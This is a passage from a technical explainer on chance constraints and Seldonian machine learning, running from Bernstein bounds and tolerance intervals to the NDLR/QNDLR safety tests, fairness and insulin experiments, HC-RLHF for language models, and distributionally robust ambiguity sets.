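inf over t > 0 of [g₀(θ) + t Σ log M_j(g_j(θ)/t) + t log(1/α)] ≤ 0

This is convex in θ, and its size doesn't depend on α. For the shop, it gives a stock of 100 + 20√(2 log 20), or about 149.

| Constraint in the stock example | Stock | Real risk of running out |
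|---|---|---|
| Exact chance constraint | 132.9 | 5.0% |
| Conditional value at risk | 141.3 | 2.0% |
| Bernstein | 149.0 | 0.7% |

The shop can calculate its exact answer, so it doesn't need either approximation, but the example shows how much caution they add. The excess shrinks for rarer events. Nemirovski calculated bounds for a weighted sum of 256 independent variables, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. At a risk of 5%, the CVaR bound was 25% above the true quantile and the Bernstein bound was 48% above it. At a risk of one in ten million, they were 3% and 9% above it.

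Nemirovski and Shapiro tested the Bernstein approximation on an invented investment problem: divide one dollar among cash and 64 risky assets to maximize the profit that the portfolio reaches with probability at least 95%. The returns were correlated because they combined 64 individual log-normal variables with 8 shared ones, all independent. The approximation doesn't apply directly to log-normal variables, whose moment generating functions are infinite, so Nemirovski and Shapiro rounded the variables down to a grid of values. They compared the result with a scenario program built from sampled returns, and measured the real risk in 10,000 simulations.

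| Method | Profit level | Simulated risk of falling short |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on what any portfolio can achieve | 7.99% | – |
| Bernstein | 5.86% | 0.2% |
| Scenario program, 14,684 samples | 5.57% | 0.1% |
| Bernstein, tuned | 6.89% | 4.3% |
| Scenario program, tuned to 550 samples | 6.74% | 4.0% |
| Protection against every possible return | 0% | – |

The scenario method and the Bernstein approximation were both far more cautious than the 5% limit required. Tuning loosens a method until simulations show a real risk just under the limit. For the Bernstein approximation, this meant entering a risk of 30% instead of 5%. Nemirovski and Shapiro concluded that the scenario method has "no advantages whatsoever" where the Bernstein approximation applies, though they called the experiments inconclusive. That condition matters a great deal, because the Bernstein approximation used the independence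 and exact distributions of all 72 variables, while a scenario program needs only samples. Tuning also relied on the known distribution, because the simulated returns were drawn from it.

### Plugging in estimates

Nemirovski wrote in 2012 that knowing the distribution precisely or almost precisely is "an exception rather than a rule", especially in decision-making. An obvious response is to estimate the distribution from data and solve the program as if the estimate were exact.

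Suppose the shop knows that demand is normal but not its mean or standard deviation, and has 50 independent days of demand records. It calculates the sample mean X̄ and the sample standard deviation s, and stocks X̄ + 1.645s. The real risk of running out is then above 5% for about 52% of the possible 50-day records, and above 10% for about one in 20.

Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour (2019) found the same thing by simulation in *Using Uncertainty Data in Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning*. They drew 10,000 data sets of 100 observations each from a standard normal distribution and set a 95% constraint. The plug-in solution violated the constraint in about 51% of the data sets, and still did in about half of them when each had 100,000 observations.

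More data can't lower the failure rate, because the solution lies on the boundary of the constraint. The true answer is the smallest stock that satisfies the constraint, so any estimate that comes out slightly low violates it, and an estimate is about as likely to come out low as high. More data does reduce the size of the violation. With 100,000 observations, the real risk would usually be between 4.9% and 5.1%. A shopkeeper wouldn't care about that difference, but under a Seldonian guarantee even a tiny violation is a failure, and an algorithm that fails half the time doesn't satisfy the guarantee for any δ below one half.

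The same failure occurs in the hiring example. Suppose each of the 10,000 companies estimates d from its own 1,000 applicants and picks the line with the smallest squared error among those whose estimated |d| is at most 0.1. The chosen line will have an estimated d of −0.1. The true d will be below −0.1 for about half of the companies, so around 5,000 will get an unacceptable line, but δ = 0.05 allows at most 500.

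The shop can correct for estimation error by using a larger multiple of s. It needs a factor k for which X̄ + ks is at least the true 95th percentile in 95% of data sets. Statisticians call the result a normal tolerance bound. The factor is

k = t / √n

where n is the number of observations and t is the 95th percentile of a noncentral t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and noncentrality parameter 1.645√n. For n = 50, k is about 2.07. The stock then averages about 141, or eight units more than a shop that knew the distribution would hold. With 500 observations the factor falls to about 1.76 and the average stock to about 135.

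If demand is normally distributed, then with probability 95% over the demand records, the stock this procedure chooses has a true risk of at most 5%. This is the nested guarantee from the previous section, so the procedure, which uses only textbook statistics, is a Seldonian algorithm for this one problem.

Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour extend the idea to the vector case. From the sample they calculate a distance r₁ within which the true mean vector lies with probability 1 − β, and a similar distance r₂ for the covariance matrix. In the workshop's notation, their constraint is

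μ̂ᵀθ + r₁‖θ‖ + z√(θᵀ(Σ̂ + r₂I)θ) ≤ b

where μ̂ and Σ̂ are the estimates, ‖θ‖ is the length of the vector θ, and I is the identity matrix. Any θ that passes satisfies the true chance constraint with probability at least 1 − 2β. The two distances don't depend on θ, so when they hold, they hold for every solution at once. An optimizer therefore can't exploit lucky errors in the way that it could when each of 100 models had its own separate test. In the simulation where plugging in failed 51% of the time, this version, with β = 0.001, never broke the constraint.

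The plug-in method sometimes does better. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour also simulated a car avoiding an oncoming car that turns across its path, with an allowed collision risk of 5%. The plug-in plan, based on 5,000 sampled trajectories, had a real risk of about 0.3%. The corrected plans had a risk of zero, because the car braked sharply. They attribute the low risks partly to Boole's inequality, which they used to split the 5% over many constraints, and partly to planning the whole route in advance without reacting to the other car. The caution added for computational reasons happened to cover the estimation error, but nothing in the plug-in method ensures that it will.

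Later work keeps the same structure. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) tightens the overall guarantee by counting possible estimation failures once per obstacle at each time step, instead of once per side of each obstacle. For one four-sided obstacle, ten time steps and β = 0.001, this lowers the bound on the probability of an unsafe plan from 8% to 2%. In *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026), a controller that is still learning how its system behaves chooses only from a "pessimistic" set that allows for estimation error.

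### Assumptions that the data can't easily check

All these corrections allow for an unknown mean and covariance, but they still assume normality. Suppose the shop uses the tolerance bound when demand is really 80 plus an exponential variable with mean 20. With 50 observations, the real risk exceeds 5% in roughly half of all data sets, when it should do so in only 5% of them. With 500 observations, it exceeds 5% in more than 90% of them. As the data grow, the stock settles at 132.9, which would be correct if demand were normal with the same mean and variance, and the real risk settles at about 7%. More data makes failure nearly certain here because it shrinks the margin for estimation error, which had partly offset the error from assuming normality.

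By Thomas and colleagues' definition, the tolerance bound is quasi-Seldonian for a shop whose demand is only roughly normal. They warn against relabelling such a method as Seldonian by declaring normality a condition of use when that condition may not hold for the problems people will apply the method to.

Independence can be even harder to check. Nemirovski considers 15 assets whose returns vary within known ranges, and looks for the portfolio that guarantees the highest profit with probability at least 99%. If the returns are independent, the Bernstein approximation finds a diversified portfolio with a guaranteed profit of 5.5%. If they are uncorrelated but possibly dependent, the best guarantee is 1.0%, from putting everything into one asset. Under some uncorrelated distributions, every asset has its worst possible year at once with probability at least 1%, and the diversified portfolio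 then loses money. Nemirovski calls assuming independence in finance an "act of faith", and calculates that an investor with one observation a year would need more than 60 years of data to tell independence from this bad case with 99% reliability.

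## How does a Seldonian algorithm get a guarantee without knowing the distribution?

The tolerance bound in the stock example doesn't require knowing the mean or standard deviation of demand, but it does require demand to be normal. Most Seldonian algorithms don't require normality, or need it to hold only approximately. They choose a solution using part of the data and then test it on the rest. The test is strict enough that an unacceptable solution has only a small chance of passing, whatever the distribution. The distribution mainly affects how often the algorithm returns a solution.

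### Non-discriminatory linear regression

For the hiring example, Thomas and colleagues designed an algorithm that they call non-discriminatory linear regression (NDLR). The user supplies the records of past applicants, the limit of 0.1 on |d|, a δ of 0.05, and a bound on how large the prediction errors can be. NDLR then works as follows:

1. It puts 20% of the records in a set D₁ and the other 80% in a set D₂.
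2. Using only D₁, it looks for the line with the smallest squared error among those it predicts will pass the test in step 4. This line is the candidate solution.
3. It pairs each group A applicant in D₂ with a group B applicant until one group runs out. For each pair, it takes the candidate's prediction error for the first applicant minus its error for the second. These differences, Z₁, …, Zₙ, each have expected value d(θ), so their average Z̄ is an estimate of d(θ).
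4. It calculates a margin h and returns the candidate if Z̄ + h and −Z̄ + h are both at most 0.1. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found (NSF).

Steps 3 and 4 are the safety test. The margin h is large enough that Z̄ + h falls below the true d(θ) with probability at most δ/2, and likewise for −Z̄ + h and −d(θ). If Z̄ is −0.03 and h is 0.05, the larger of the two sums is 0.08 and the company gets its line. If h is 0.08, the larger sum is 0.11 and the company gets NSF, even though the estimate is well within the limit.

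### Why the choice of candidate doesn't matter

The proof holds D₁ fixed, which also fixes the candidate. D₂ is independent of D₁, so Z₁, …, Zₙ are an i.i.d. sample with mean d(θ), just as they would be if someone had chosen the line before collecting any data.

Suppose the candidate is unacceptable because d(θ) > 0.1. NDLR returns it only if Z̄ + h ≤ 0.1, so Z̄ + h must be below d(θ). The choice of h limits the probability of that to δ/2. If d(θ) < −0.1, the same argument applies to −Z̄ + h. If the candidate is acceptable, neither possible output is a failure. The probability of returning an unacceptable line is therefore at most δ/2 for every possible D₁, so it is also at most δ/2 on average over D₁.

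This argument holds however NDLR finds the candidate, even if someone deliberately chooses a bad line, as long as the choice doesn't use D₂. *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a UMass Amherst tutorial from the project behind the framework, makes the same point. In the earlier example with 100 unacceptable models, choosing one model first and testing only that one lowers the probability of returning an unacceptable model from 99.4% to at most 5%.

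The proof also shows that NDLR is stricter than it needs to be. Thomas and colleagues give each side of the test δ/2 so that the two add up to δ. But d(θ) can't be above 0.1 and below −0.1 at once, so only one side can wrongly pass a given candidate, and each side could use the full δ.

The argument is the same for other constraints. The algorithm uses the held-out data to compute an upper bound on g(θ) and returns the candidate only if the bound is at most zero. The bound falls below the true value with probability at most δ. According to the home page of UMass Amherst's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, later work has produced machine-checked proofs of such guarantees. These proofs show that the guarantee follows from a valid bound, but someone still has to supply that bound.

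### How much data the test needs

NDLR gets its margin from Hoeffding's inequality. If every Z lies in a known interval of length R, then with probability at least 1 − δ/2,

d(θ) ≤ Z̄ + R√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

This holds for every distribution on the interval and every sample size. A second algorithm, quasi-non-discriminatory linear regression (QNDLR), uses the bound from Student's t-test instead:

d(θ) ≤ Z̄ + t·s/√n

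Here s is the sample standard deviation of the differences, and t is the 1 − δ/2 quantile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, about 1.96 for large samples. The bound is exact if the differences are normally distributed. Otherwise it relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations is approximately normal, so QNDLR is only quasi-Seldonian.

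Suppose the company wants a margin of 0.05, which would let a line with d = −0.05 pass about half the time. Let the differences have a range of 6 and a standard deviation of √2, the true standard deviation for a line with slope 1.

| Bound | Pairs in D₂ | Applicants in total |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 26,600 | 66,400 |
| Student's t | 3,100 | 7,700 |

A variable with a range of 6 can have a standard deviation as large as 3, and Hoeffding's bound must hold even then. This increases the data required by a factor of about 4.5, and the inequality's looseness accounts for most of the remaining difference between the two bounds. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs with either bound, whereas reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.005 increases Hoeffding's requirement by only about 60%.

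R must be the range of the difference between two errors. If a single error has a range of b, the difference has a range of 2b. The supplement's pseudocode uses b, so its margin is half what the inequality requires. (Elsewhere the supplement describes b as the largest size of an error, in which case the difference would have a range of 4b.) With half the margin, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of passing an unacceptable line to about 40%, instead of the 2.5% that NDLR is supposed to ensure. This matters little in the hiring example because the bound is so loose. With 26,600 pairs, half the margin is still 2.9 standard errors, and a normally distributed average is that far from its mean in a given direction only about 0.2% of the time.

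A more basic problem with applying NDLR to this example is that normal variables have no finite range. The supplement assumes that scores and aptitudes lie between −3 and 3, but its simulated applicants come from normal distributions, and about 8% of the scores in group A are above 3. No value of R is valid, so the strict guarantee doesn't cover the example that Thomas and colleagues use to introduce it. The t bound is exact here because the difference between two errors is normal for any line, so the approximate algorithm has the sounder guarantee in this example.

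Thomas and colleagues ran both algorithms on 200 simulated training sets of each size. NDLR needed around 300,000 applicants before it returned a line more than half the time, and QNDLR needed around 10,000. NDLR never returned an unacceptable line, and QNDLR returned one with a probability below 5%.

### Finding a candidate that will pass

The guarantee holds for any candidate, including the least-squares line, but that line has a d of about −0.67, so it would fail the test practically every time. The search in step 2 therefore predicts whether each line would pass. It uses D₁ to compute the line's average difference, adds a predicted margin based on the size of D₂, and rejects the line if the resulting bound is above 0.1.

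The search also tends to overestimate the chance that a line will pass the test, because it picks lines that happen to look good on D₁. QNDLR compensates by doubling the predicted margin, which UMass Amherst calls "a hack". Part of the doubling corrects a miscount, because the prediction uses the number of applicants in D₂ but the test has only about half as many pairs.

With 10,000 applicants, D₂ contains about 4,000 pairs and the margin in the t-test is about 0.043, so a candidate passes if its estimated d on D₂ is within 0.057 of zero. The predicted margin is about 0.061, so the search considers only lines whose estimated d on D₁ is within 0.039 of zero. Of these, the line with an estimated d of −0.039 has the smallest squared error. This estimate uses only 1,000 pairs and has a standard error of about 0.045, so around 9% of candidates are unacceptable. About 60% of candidates pass the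 test, which fits the simulations. An unacceptable candidate passes at most 2.5% of the time, so fewer than one company in 400 would get an unacceptable line, although δ = 0.05 allows one in 20.

Getting the guarantee without knowing the distribution makes the line less accurate. A typical returned line has a slope of about 0.98 and a mean squared error of 0.96, compared with an error of 0.91 for the best acceptable line when the distribution is known.

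The companies in the earlier sections have only 1,000 applicants each, so D₂ contains 400 pairs, and for a line with slope 1 the margin alone is about 0.14. No acceptable line can be expected to pass, so practically every company gets NSF. A company needs about 1,900 applicants before the margin falls to 0.1.

Splitting the data adds to this problem, because the algorithm can't use the same record both to choose the line and to test it. *Safe noisy policy learning*, the method in *SNPL* (2025), avoids the split. It is meant for online experiments, where effects are small relative to noise and, according to the paper, splitting often leaves too little statistical power. The method relies on algorithmic stability, which means changing a single record has little effect on what the algorithm chooses. A stable algorithm can fit chance patterns in the data only slightly, so it can use the whole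 data set both to choose and to test, and still give high-probability guarantees.

### When the algorithm returns No Solution Found

Every problem has at least one Seldonian algorithm, the trivial one that always returns NSF, because NSF counts as acceptable by definition. But the consequences of returning NSF may be unacceptable. The company still has to rank its applicants, and if it goes back to a least-squares line, they face a d of −0.67 and the guarantee has not protected them. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend NSF mainly for cases where the algorithm is supposed to improve on a method already in place. They say the Seldonian formulation may not be viable if a new decision has to be made and there is no acceptable fallback.

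They also mention a weaker standard for users with too little data. It reverses the burden of proof, so the algorithm must avoid only solutions that a third party could show, from the same data and with high confidence, to be unacceptable. In the hiring example, a small company would nearly always get a line, but possibly one with a |d| well above 0.1. They don't pursue the idea, because it wouldn't give the user a satisfying guarantee.

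*Conformal Policy Control* has a less abrupt fallback. It always returns a policy, but the user must start with one already known to be safe. The method also takes a new policy that may perform better, and it limits how much more likely any action can be under the deployed policy than under the safe one. A tight limit keeps the deployed policy close to the safe one, and loosening the limit moves it toward the new one. The method uses data from the safe policy to set the limit.

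### The assumptions that remain

The safety test replaces knowledge of the distribution with a shorter list of assumptions:

- The records are i.i.d. and come from the same distribution as the cases that the solution will be used on.
- The range of the estimates is known, if the test uses Hoeffding's inequality, or their average is close to normal, if it uses the t bound.
- Each estimate of g is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is the true g(θ).
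- Nothing in the test data influenced the choice of candidate.
- The fallback after NSF is acceptable.

The third assumption rules out some natural definitions of g. Suppose a company wants the proportion of applicants it invites from one group to be at least 80% of the proportion it invites from the other. It can estimate each proportion without bias, but the ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally biased. Thomas and colleagues avoid this problem by computing a confidence interval for each proportion and combining the two. If the first proportion is between 0.45 and 0.55 and the second between 0.50 and 0.60, the first is at least 0.45/0.60, or 75%, of the second. This bound is below 80%, so the test fails, even though the midpoints give a ratio of 91%.

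The fourth assumption is easy to break by accident. If a company gets NSF, adjusts its settings and tries again with the same D₂, it has run two tests, and its risk of an unacceptable line can be up to twice as high. The first assumption fails if applicants change over time, and the algorithm's output doesn't show either problem.

### The 2019 experiments

Thomas and colleagues tested the framework on three tasks in their *Science* paper. The first was to predict the Brazilian students' average grades over their first three semesters. They required the difference d between the average errors for women and men to be within 0.05 grade points of zero, with δ = 0.05. Each method predicted each student's grade after training on all the other students.

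| Method | Estimated d |
|---|---|
| Least squares | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Least squares with a penalty on d, λ = 0.1 | −0.26 |
| Least squares with a penalty on d, λ = 1 | −0.04 |
| QNDLR | 0.03 |
| QNDLR with a penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.03 |
| QNDLR with a penalty, λ = 1 | 0.01 |

A negative value means the method underestimated women relative to men. QNDLR's squared error was slightly higher than the standard methods'. A penalty can be combined with the safety test, as in the last two rows. The penalty affects only the choice of candidate, so a badly chosen λ can't weaken the guarantee. By contrast, ordinary least squares with λ = 0.1 did barely better than with no penalty.

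QNDLR returned a solution in all 43,303 runs, one for each student. Any two of the training sets differed by only one student, so this is weaker evidence for the guarantee than the number of runs suggests. The runs show that QNDLR works on this data set, but they are very little evidence of how often it would fail on a fresh sample of students, which is the probability that δ limits.

The second task, classification, is a better test of that. The team predicted whether a student's average would be at least 3.0, and limited unfairness between men and women in five ways:

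| Definition of fairness | What it compares | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Share of students predicted to reach 3.0 | Ratio of at least 0.8 |
| Demographic parity | Share of students predicted to reach 3.0 | 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | False negative rate | 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate | 0.2 |
| Equalized odds | Both error rates | 0.35 |

For each fairness definition and training set size, they drew 250 training sets from the student records and checked the resulting classifiers on other students. They tested one Seldonian and one quasi-Seldonian algorithm, and each broke the fairness limit in fewer than 5% of trials for all five definitions at every size. Standard classifiers usually broke the limit, and two methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, broke it in some settings. With small training sets, these two methods often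 returned unfair classifiers even under the definitions they were built for.

The comparison is somewhat uneven. Fairness Constraints targets disparate impact, and the Fairlearn code that the team used could enforce only demographic parity and equalized odds, so both were judged partly on tasks they weren't designed for. Both also always return a classifier, while the Seldonian algorithms could return NSF (No Solution Found), which counted as a success. The Seldonian algorithms often returned NSF when they had little data, and in some cases the classifiers they did return were less accurate. But the option to return no classifier is a large part of what the framework offers, and with enough data the Seldonian algorithms consistently returned fair classifiers about as accurate as the best alternatives.

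The third task was to adjust insulin doses for a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes. Before each meal, a formula with two personal settings calculates the dose from the person's blood sugar and the carbohydrates in the meal. The physician gives a range for each setting, and on each day of data collection the simulation draws both settings at random from those ranges. The algorithm then considers 27 narrower sets of ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area. The objective penalizes high and low blood sugar. The constraint requires that low blood sugar, which can be fatal, be no more common than under the physician's ranges.

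This algorithm has so few candidates that it can test them all on the same days instead of splitting the data. It computes 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the physician's ranges, and allows each an error probability of 0.05/28. By Boole's inequality, the probability that any of the bounds is wrong is then at most 0.05. This makes each interval about one and a half times as wide as it would be with a single candidate. To evaluate a candidate, the algorithm essentially averages the days on which the settings happened to fall within that candidate's ranges, with an adjustment from an approximate model of the patient to reduce noise.

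In 200 trials for each amount of data, the algorithm never chose ranges that made low blood sugar more common. It sometimes found an improvement after one month of data and always did after about five. Without the constraint, the same algorithm often made low blood sugar more common when it had little data, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. The unconstrained algorithm needed about 75 days of data to bring that risk down to 5%, and by then the constrained algorithm was already returning solutions frequently, so the guarantee delayed improvements very little in this case.

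However, the guarantee is only that the algorithm will not make low blood sugar worse than it was during data collection. The physician's ranges included settings that often caused dangerously low blood sugar, and the simulated patient was exposed to them in that period. The algorithm also relies on the t bound with perhaps 20 days of data per candidate, so it is quasi-Seldonian, like QNDLR. Of the algorithms in the three experiments, only one of the two classifiers was designed to meet the strict definition, though the main text of the *Science* paper often calls the others Seldonian too.

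Later reinforcement learning work has tried to learn more from limited data. In *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners and can learn only from past records. They model the environment and the types of partner the agent might meet, which reduces the number of records it needs to find a better policy.

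### Language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the same scheme to language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, builds on Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score how helpful a response is and another, the cost model, to score how harmful it is. Safe RLHF then trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average cost below a threshold τ, but it doesn't guarantee that the finished model will meet the threshold.

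During training, HC-RLHF replaces the average cost with a pessimistic estimate, the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation, for the same reason that QNDLR doubles its predicted margin. After training, it has the model respond to held-out prompts, scores the responses with the cost model, and computes a t bound on the average cost. If the bound is at most τ, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns NSF, and the developer might go back to the base model. The proof is essentially the one for NDLR. It explicitly assumes normality, so HC-RLHF is quasi-Seldonian by the 2019 definition.

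To check the guarantee, the team ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using resampled training sets of 1,000 prompts and δ = 0.1. All 30 models passed the safety test and met the threshold on a large separate data set. If the runs were independent, 30 successes would be just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. But the runs aren't independent, because the resampled training sets overlap. And since no candidate failed the test, the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

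In another experiment, the team tried five thresholds, once each, on a model with 3 billion parameters. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's response more helpful in 55% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 30%. It rated HC-RLHF's more harmless in 46% and Safe RLHF's in 29%. HC-RLHF's extra caution therefore didn't seem to make the model less helpful.

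The guarantee covers only the cost model's scores. Scoring more responses is easy because it needs no human, but if the cost model underrates some kind of harm, the extra scores only tighten the bound around the wrong value.

The threshold is also hard to interpret. The cost model learns from comparisons between pairs of responses, so its training objective depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave the objective unchanged, so the comparisons can't establish that zero separates harmless responses from harmful ones. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it, but HC-RLHF leaves these terms out. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) trains its cost model on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, which gives the scores a reference point, and compares the model's classifications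 with human ones on 1,000 prompts. However, it enforces safety with a fixed penalty whose size was chosen by trying several values, so it brings back the problem of choosing λ.

Even with a perfect cost model, a limit on the average cost would allow a few very harmful responses if the rest were harmless enough. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) instead uses spectral risk measures, which give more weight to the worst outcomes, such as the conditional value at risk from the stock example. A Seldonian algorithm can also use such a measure as g, but it needs a valid high-confidence bound on it, and the worst few percent of responses provide far less data than the full set used to estimate the average.

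## Can a chance constraint be made to hold for every plausible distribution?

A planner who is unsure of the distribution can require the chance constraint to hold for every distribution that might be the true one. The planner chooses a set 𝒫 of such distributions, the ambiguity set, and requires

Pr_P(g(θ, W) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − α for every P in 𝒫

where the subscript means that W has distribution P. This is an ambiguous, or distributionally robust, chance constraint. If 𝒫 contains the true distribution, any solution that satisfies the constraint has V(θ) ≤ α. A larger set is more likely to contain the true distribution but demands more caution.

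The worst-case approach is about as old as chance constraints. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) traces it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on a stock problem much like the shop's. *Ambiguous chance constrained problems and robust optimization* (Erdoğan and Iyengar, 2006) applied it to chance constraints, and Thomas and colleagues cite that paper.

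Erdoğan and Iyengar's ambiguity set is a ball in the Prohorov metric around a central distribution P₀. A distribution is in the ball of radius r if it can be made from P₀ by moving a fraction r of the probability anywhere and the rest by at most r. If P₀ is the shop's normal distribution and r = 0.01, demand could be arbitrarily high on 1% of days, so the shop has to keep the risk under P₀ down to 4%. That takes a stock of about 135.0 instead of 132.9.

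Most problems have no such formula. Erdoğan and Iyengar therefore draw N values from P₀ and require the solution to work for every value within r of any of them. According to their 2005 technical report, *On two-stage convex chance constrained problems*, the solution satisfies the robust constraint with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ (2n/(α − r)) ln(2/(α − r)) + (2/(α − r)) ln(1/δ) + 2n

where n is the number of decision variables. With δ = 0.05, the shop needs 348 draws. Covering the largest of 348 demands typically takes about 159 units, far more than the 135.0 that the ambiguity set requires. This δ also differs from the Seldonian one. It covers simulated draws from P₀, which the planner has to supply along with r, and no training data enter the calculation.

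### Known mean and variance

Suppose the shop knows that demand has mean 100 and standard deviation 20 but doesn't know the shape of the distribution. The ambiguity set then contains every distribution with those two moments. Küçükyavuz and Jiang give the resulting constraint, which El Ghaoui and co-authors derived. For the workshop it is

μᵀθ + √((1 − α)/α) √(θᵀΣθ) ≤ b

This is the normal-case constraint with a larger safety factor. At α = 0.05, the factor rises from 1.645 to √19, or about 4.36, and the shop's stock rises from 132.9 to 187.2.

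The factor comes from the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. A distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ can put at most σ²/(σ² + k²) of its probability at or above μ + k. Setting this bound equal to α and solving for k gives k = σ√((1 − α)/α).

The bound can't be improved, because a distribution with only two values reaches it. Suppose the shop stocks 132.9. Demand could be about 88 on 73% of days and 133 on the other 27%, which gives the right mean and standard deviation, and the shop would run out on 27% of days. If the shop stocks more, the higher value must be further from the mean, and therefore rarer to keep the variance at 400. The worst-case probability of running out is still 10% at a stock of 160, and reaches 5% only at 187.2.

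Few shops have demand like that, and the extra stock mostly protects against distributions that nobody expects. A shop with 187.2 units runs out about once in 150,000 days if demand is normal, and on 0.5% of days with the exponential demand from the earlier example.

If the shop also knows that the distribution has a single peak, the factor falls considerably, to √(4/(9α) − 1), for any α up to one sixth.

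| What the shop knows | Stock at α = 5% | at 1% | at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, standard deviation, normal shape | 132.9 | 146.5 | 161.8 |
| Mean, standard deviation, single peak | 156.2 | 231.8 | 521.2 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 187.2 | 299.0 | 732.1 |

For rare events, the mean and standard deviation alone give an almost useless answer, since they say little about the tail.

Küçükyavuz and Jiang describe a case study by Li and co-authors that shows the same effect on a larger problem, scheduling power generation on a standard 30-bus test network with two wind farms whose output is uncertain. Adding a single-peak assumption to the known moments lowered the cost in every setting tested. A parameter controls how weak that assumption is, and the savings disappeared only when the parameter exceeded 10,000.

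The robust constraint is more cautious but easier to compute. Even where the workshop's exact chance constraint is hard to check, the robust one uses only the mean and covariance of demand, and standard solvers handle it as easily as the constraint for normally distributed demand. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) approximation adds no further caution here, because the highest 5% of demands are all equal in the worst case.

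Joint constraints are much harder. Hanasusanto, Roitch and colleagues (2016), in *Ambiguous Joint Chance Constraints under Mean and Dispersion Information*, found three conditions that together make them tractable:

- The random quantities don't multiply the decisions.
- The set of values that W can take is a cone, such as all vectors or all non-negative vectors.
- The measure of spread doubles when every deviation doubles, as the mean absolute deviation does and the variance doesn't.

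Under these conditions, they found the global optimum of problems with more than 320,000 requirements. They also proved that relaxing any one of the conditions even slightly makes the problem strongly NP-hard. A joint constraint with a known covariance matrix is therefore already intractable in general.

A shop with only sales records doesn't know its mean and standard deviation exactly. To allow for this, Jiang and Guan (2013), in *Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program*, use the set of all distributions whose mean lies in an ellipsoid around the sample mean and whose spread is at most a chosen multiple of the sample covariance. But Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, point out that such sets don't shrink to the true distribution as data accumulate, so the shop would still hold 187.2 units even with unlimited records.

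### Sets that shrink with more data

The usual remedy is to include only distributions close to an estimate of the whole distribution, and to reduce the allowed distance as the sample grows. The result depends on how the planner measures distance.

A φ-divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of their densities. Jiang and Guan prove that a robust chance constraint over a φ-divergence ball is equivalent to an ordinary chance constraint under the central estimate, with a smaller risk level α′. For the variation distance, which is the total absolute difference between the densities, α′ = α − r/2. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, α′ is the value below α that solves

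α ln(α/α′) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − α′)) = r

If demand falls into B categories, Jiang and Guan suggest a radius of r = χ²/(2N) for this divergence, where χ² is the 1 − δ quantile of the chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. With 30 categories, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formulas give:

| Days of records | Radius r | Risk level to plan for, α′ |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.043 | 1.0% |
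| 2,000 | 0.011 | 2.4% |
| 20,000 | 0.001 | 4.1% |

The chi-square radius is a large-sample approximation, so the guarantee is approximate, like QNDLR's. Jiang and Guan recommend these sets for industries with plenty of data and moment sets for industries with little.

A Kullback-Leibler ball around the raw sample also fails when the true distribution is continuous. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn explain that every distribution in the ball must give positive probability to each recorded value. A continuous distribution gives each single value probability zero, so the ball contains the true distribution with probability 0, whatever its radius. Jiang and Guan centre the ball on a smoothed density estimate instead, but they note that little research exists on how to choose the radius in that case.

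The Wasserstein distance avoids the problem because it measures the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. A continuous distribution can therefore be close to the empirical distribution, which gives each of the N recorded values probability 1/N, so the ball can be centred on the empirical distribution.

Chen and colleagues reduce the robust constraint over a Wasserstein ball to a simple test. For each recorded value, they calculate the distance to the nearest value that would break the requirement. They then add up the αN smallest distances and divide by N. If r is positive, the solution satisfies the robust constraint exactly when the result is at least r.

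Suppose the shop has 100 days of records, and demand on the five busiest days was 136, 138, 140, 143 and 148. With a radius of 1, the test requires the gaps between these demands and the stock to add up to at least 100 units. A stock of 161 leaves gaps of 25, 23, 21, 18 and 13, which add up to exactly 100. With any less stock, the shop would run out on more than 5% of days under at least one distribution in the ball.

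The average demand on those five days is 141, so a radius of only 1 unit adds 20 units of stock. In general, when the stock is above all the recorded demands, it equals r/α plus the average of the highest fraction α of those demands. When α is small, a radius slightly larger than necessary therefore adds much more stock than necessary.

### From a ball to a Seldonian guarantee

Now let 𝒫(D) be a ball around the empirical distribution of the training data D, with a radius large enough that

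Pr over D of [true distribution is in 𝒫(D)] ≥ 1 − δ

Let the algorithm a return any solution that satisfies the chance constraint for every distribution in 𝒫(D), or No Solution Found (NSF) if there is none. Whenever the ball contains the true distribution and the algorithm returns a solution,

V(a(D)) ≤ largest violation probability under any P in 𝒫(D) ≤ α

The first inequality holds because the true distribution is one of those in the ball, and the second is the robust constraint. It follows that

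Pr over D of [V(a(D)) ≤ α] ≥ 1 − δ

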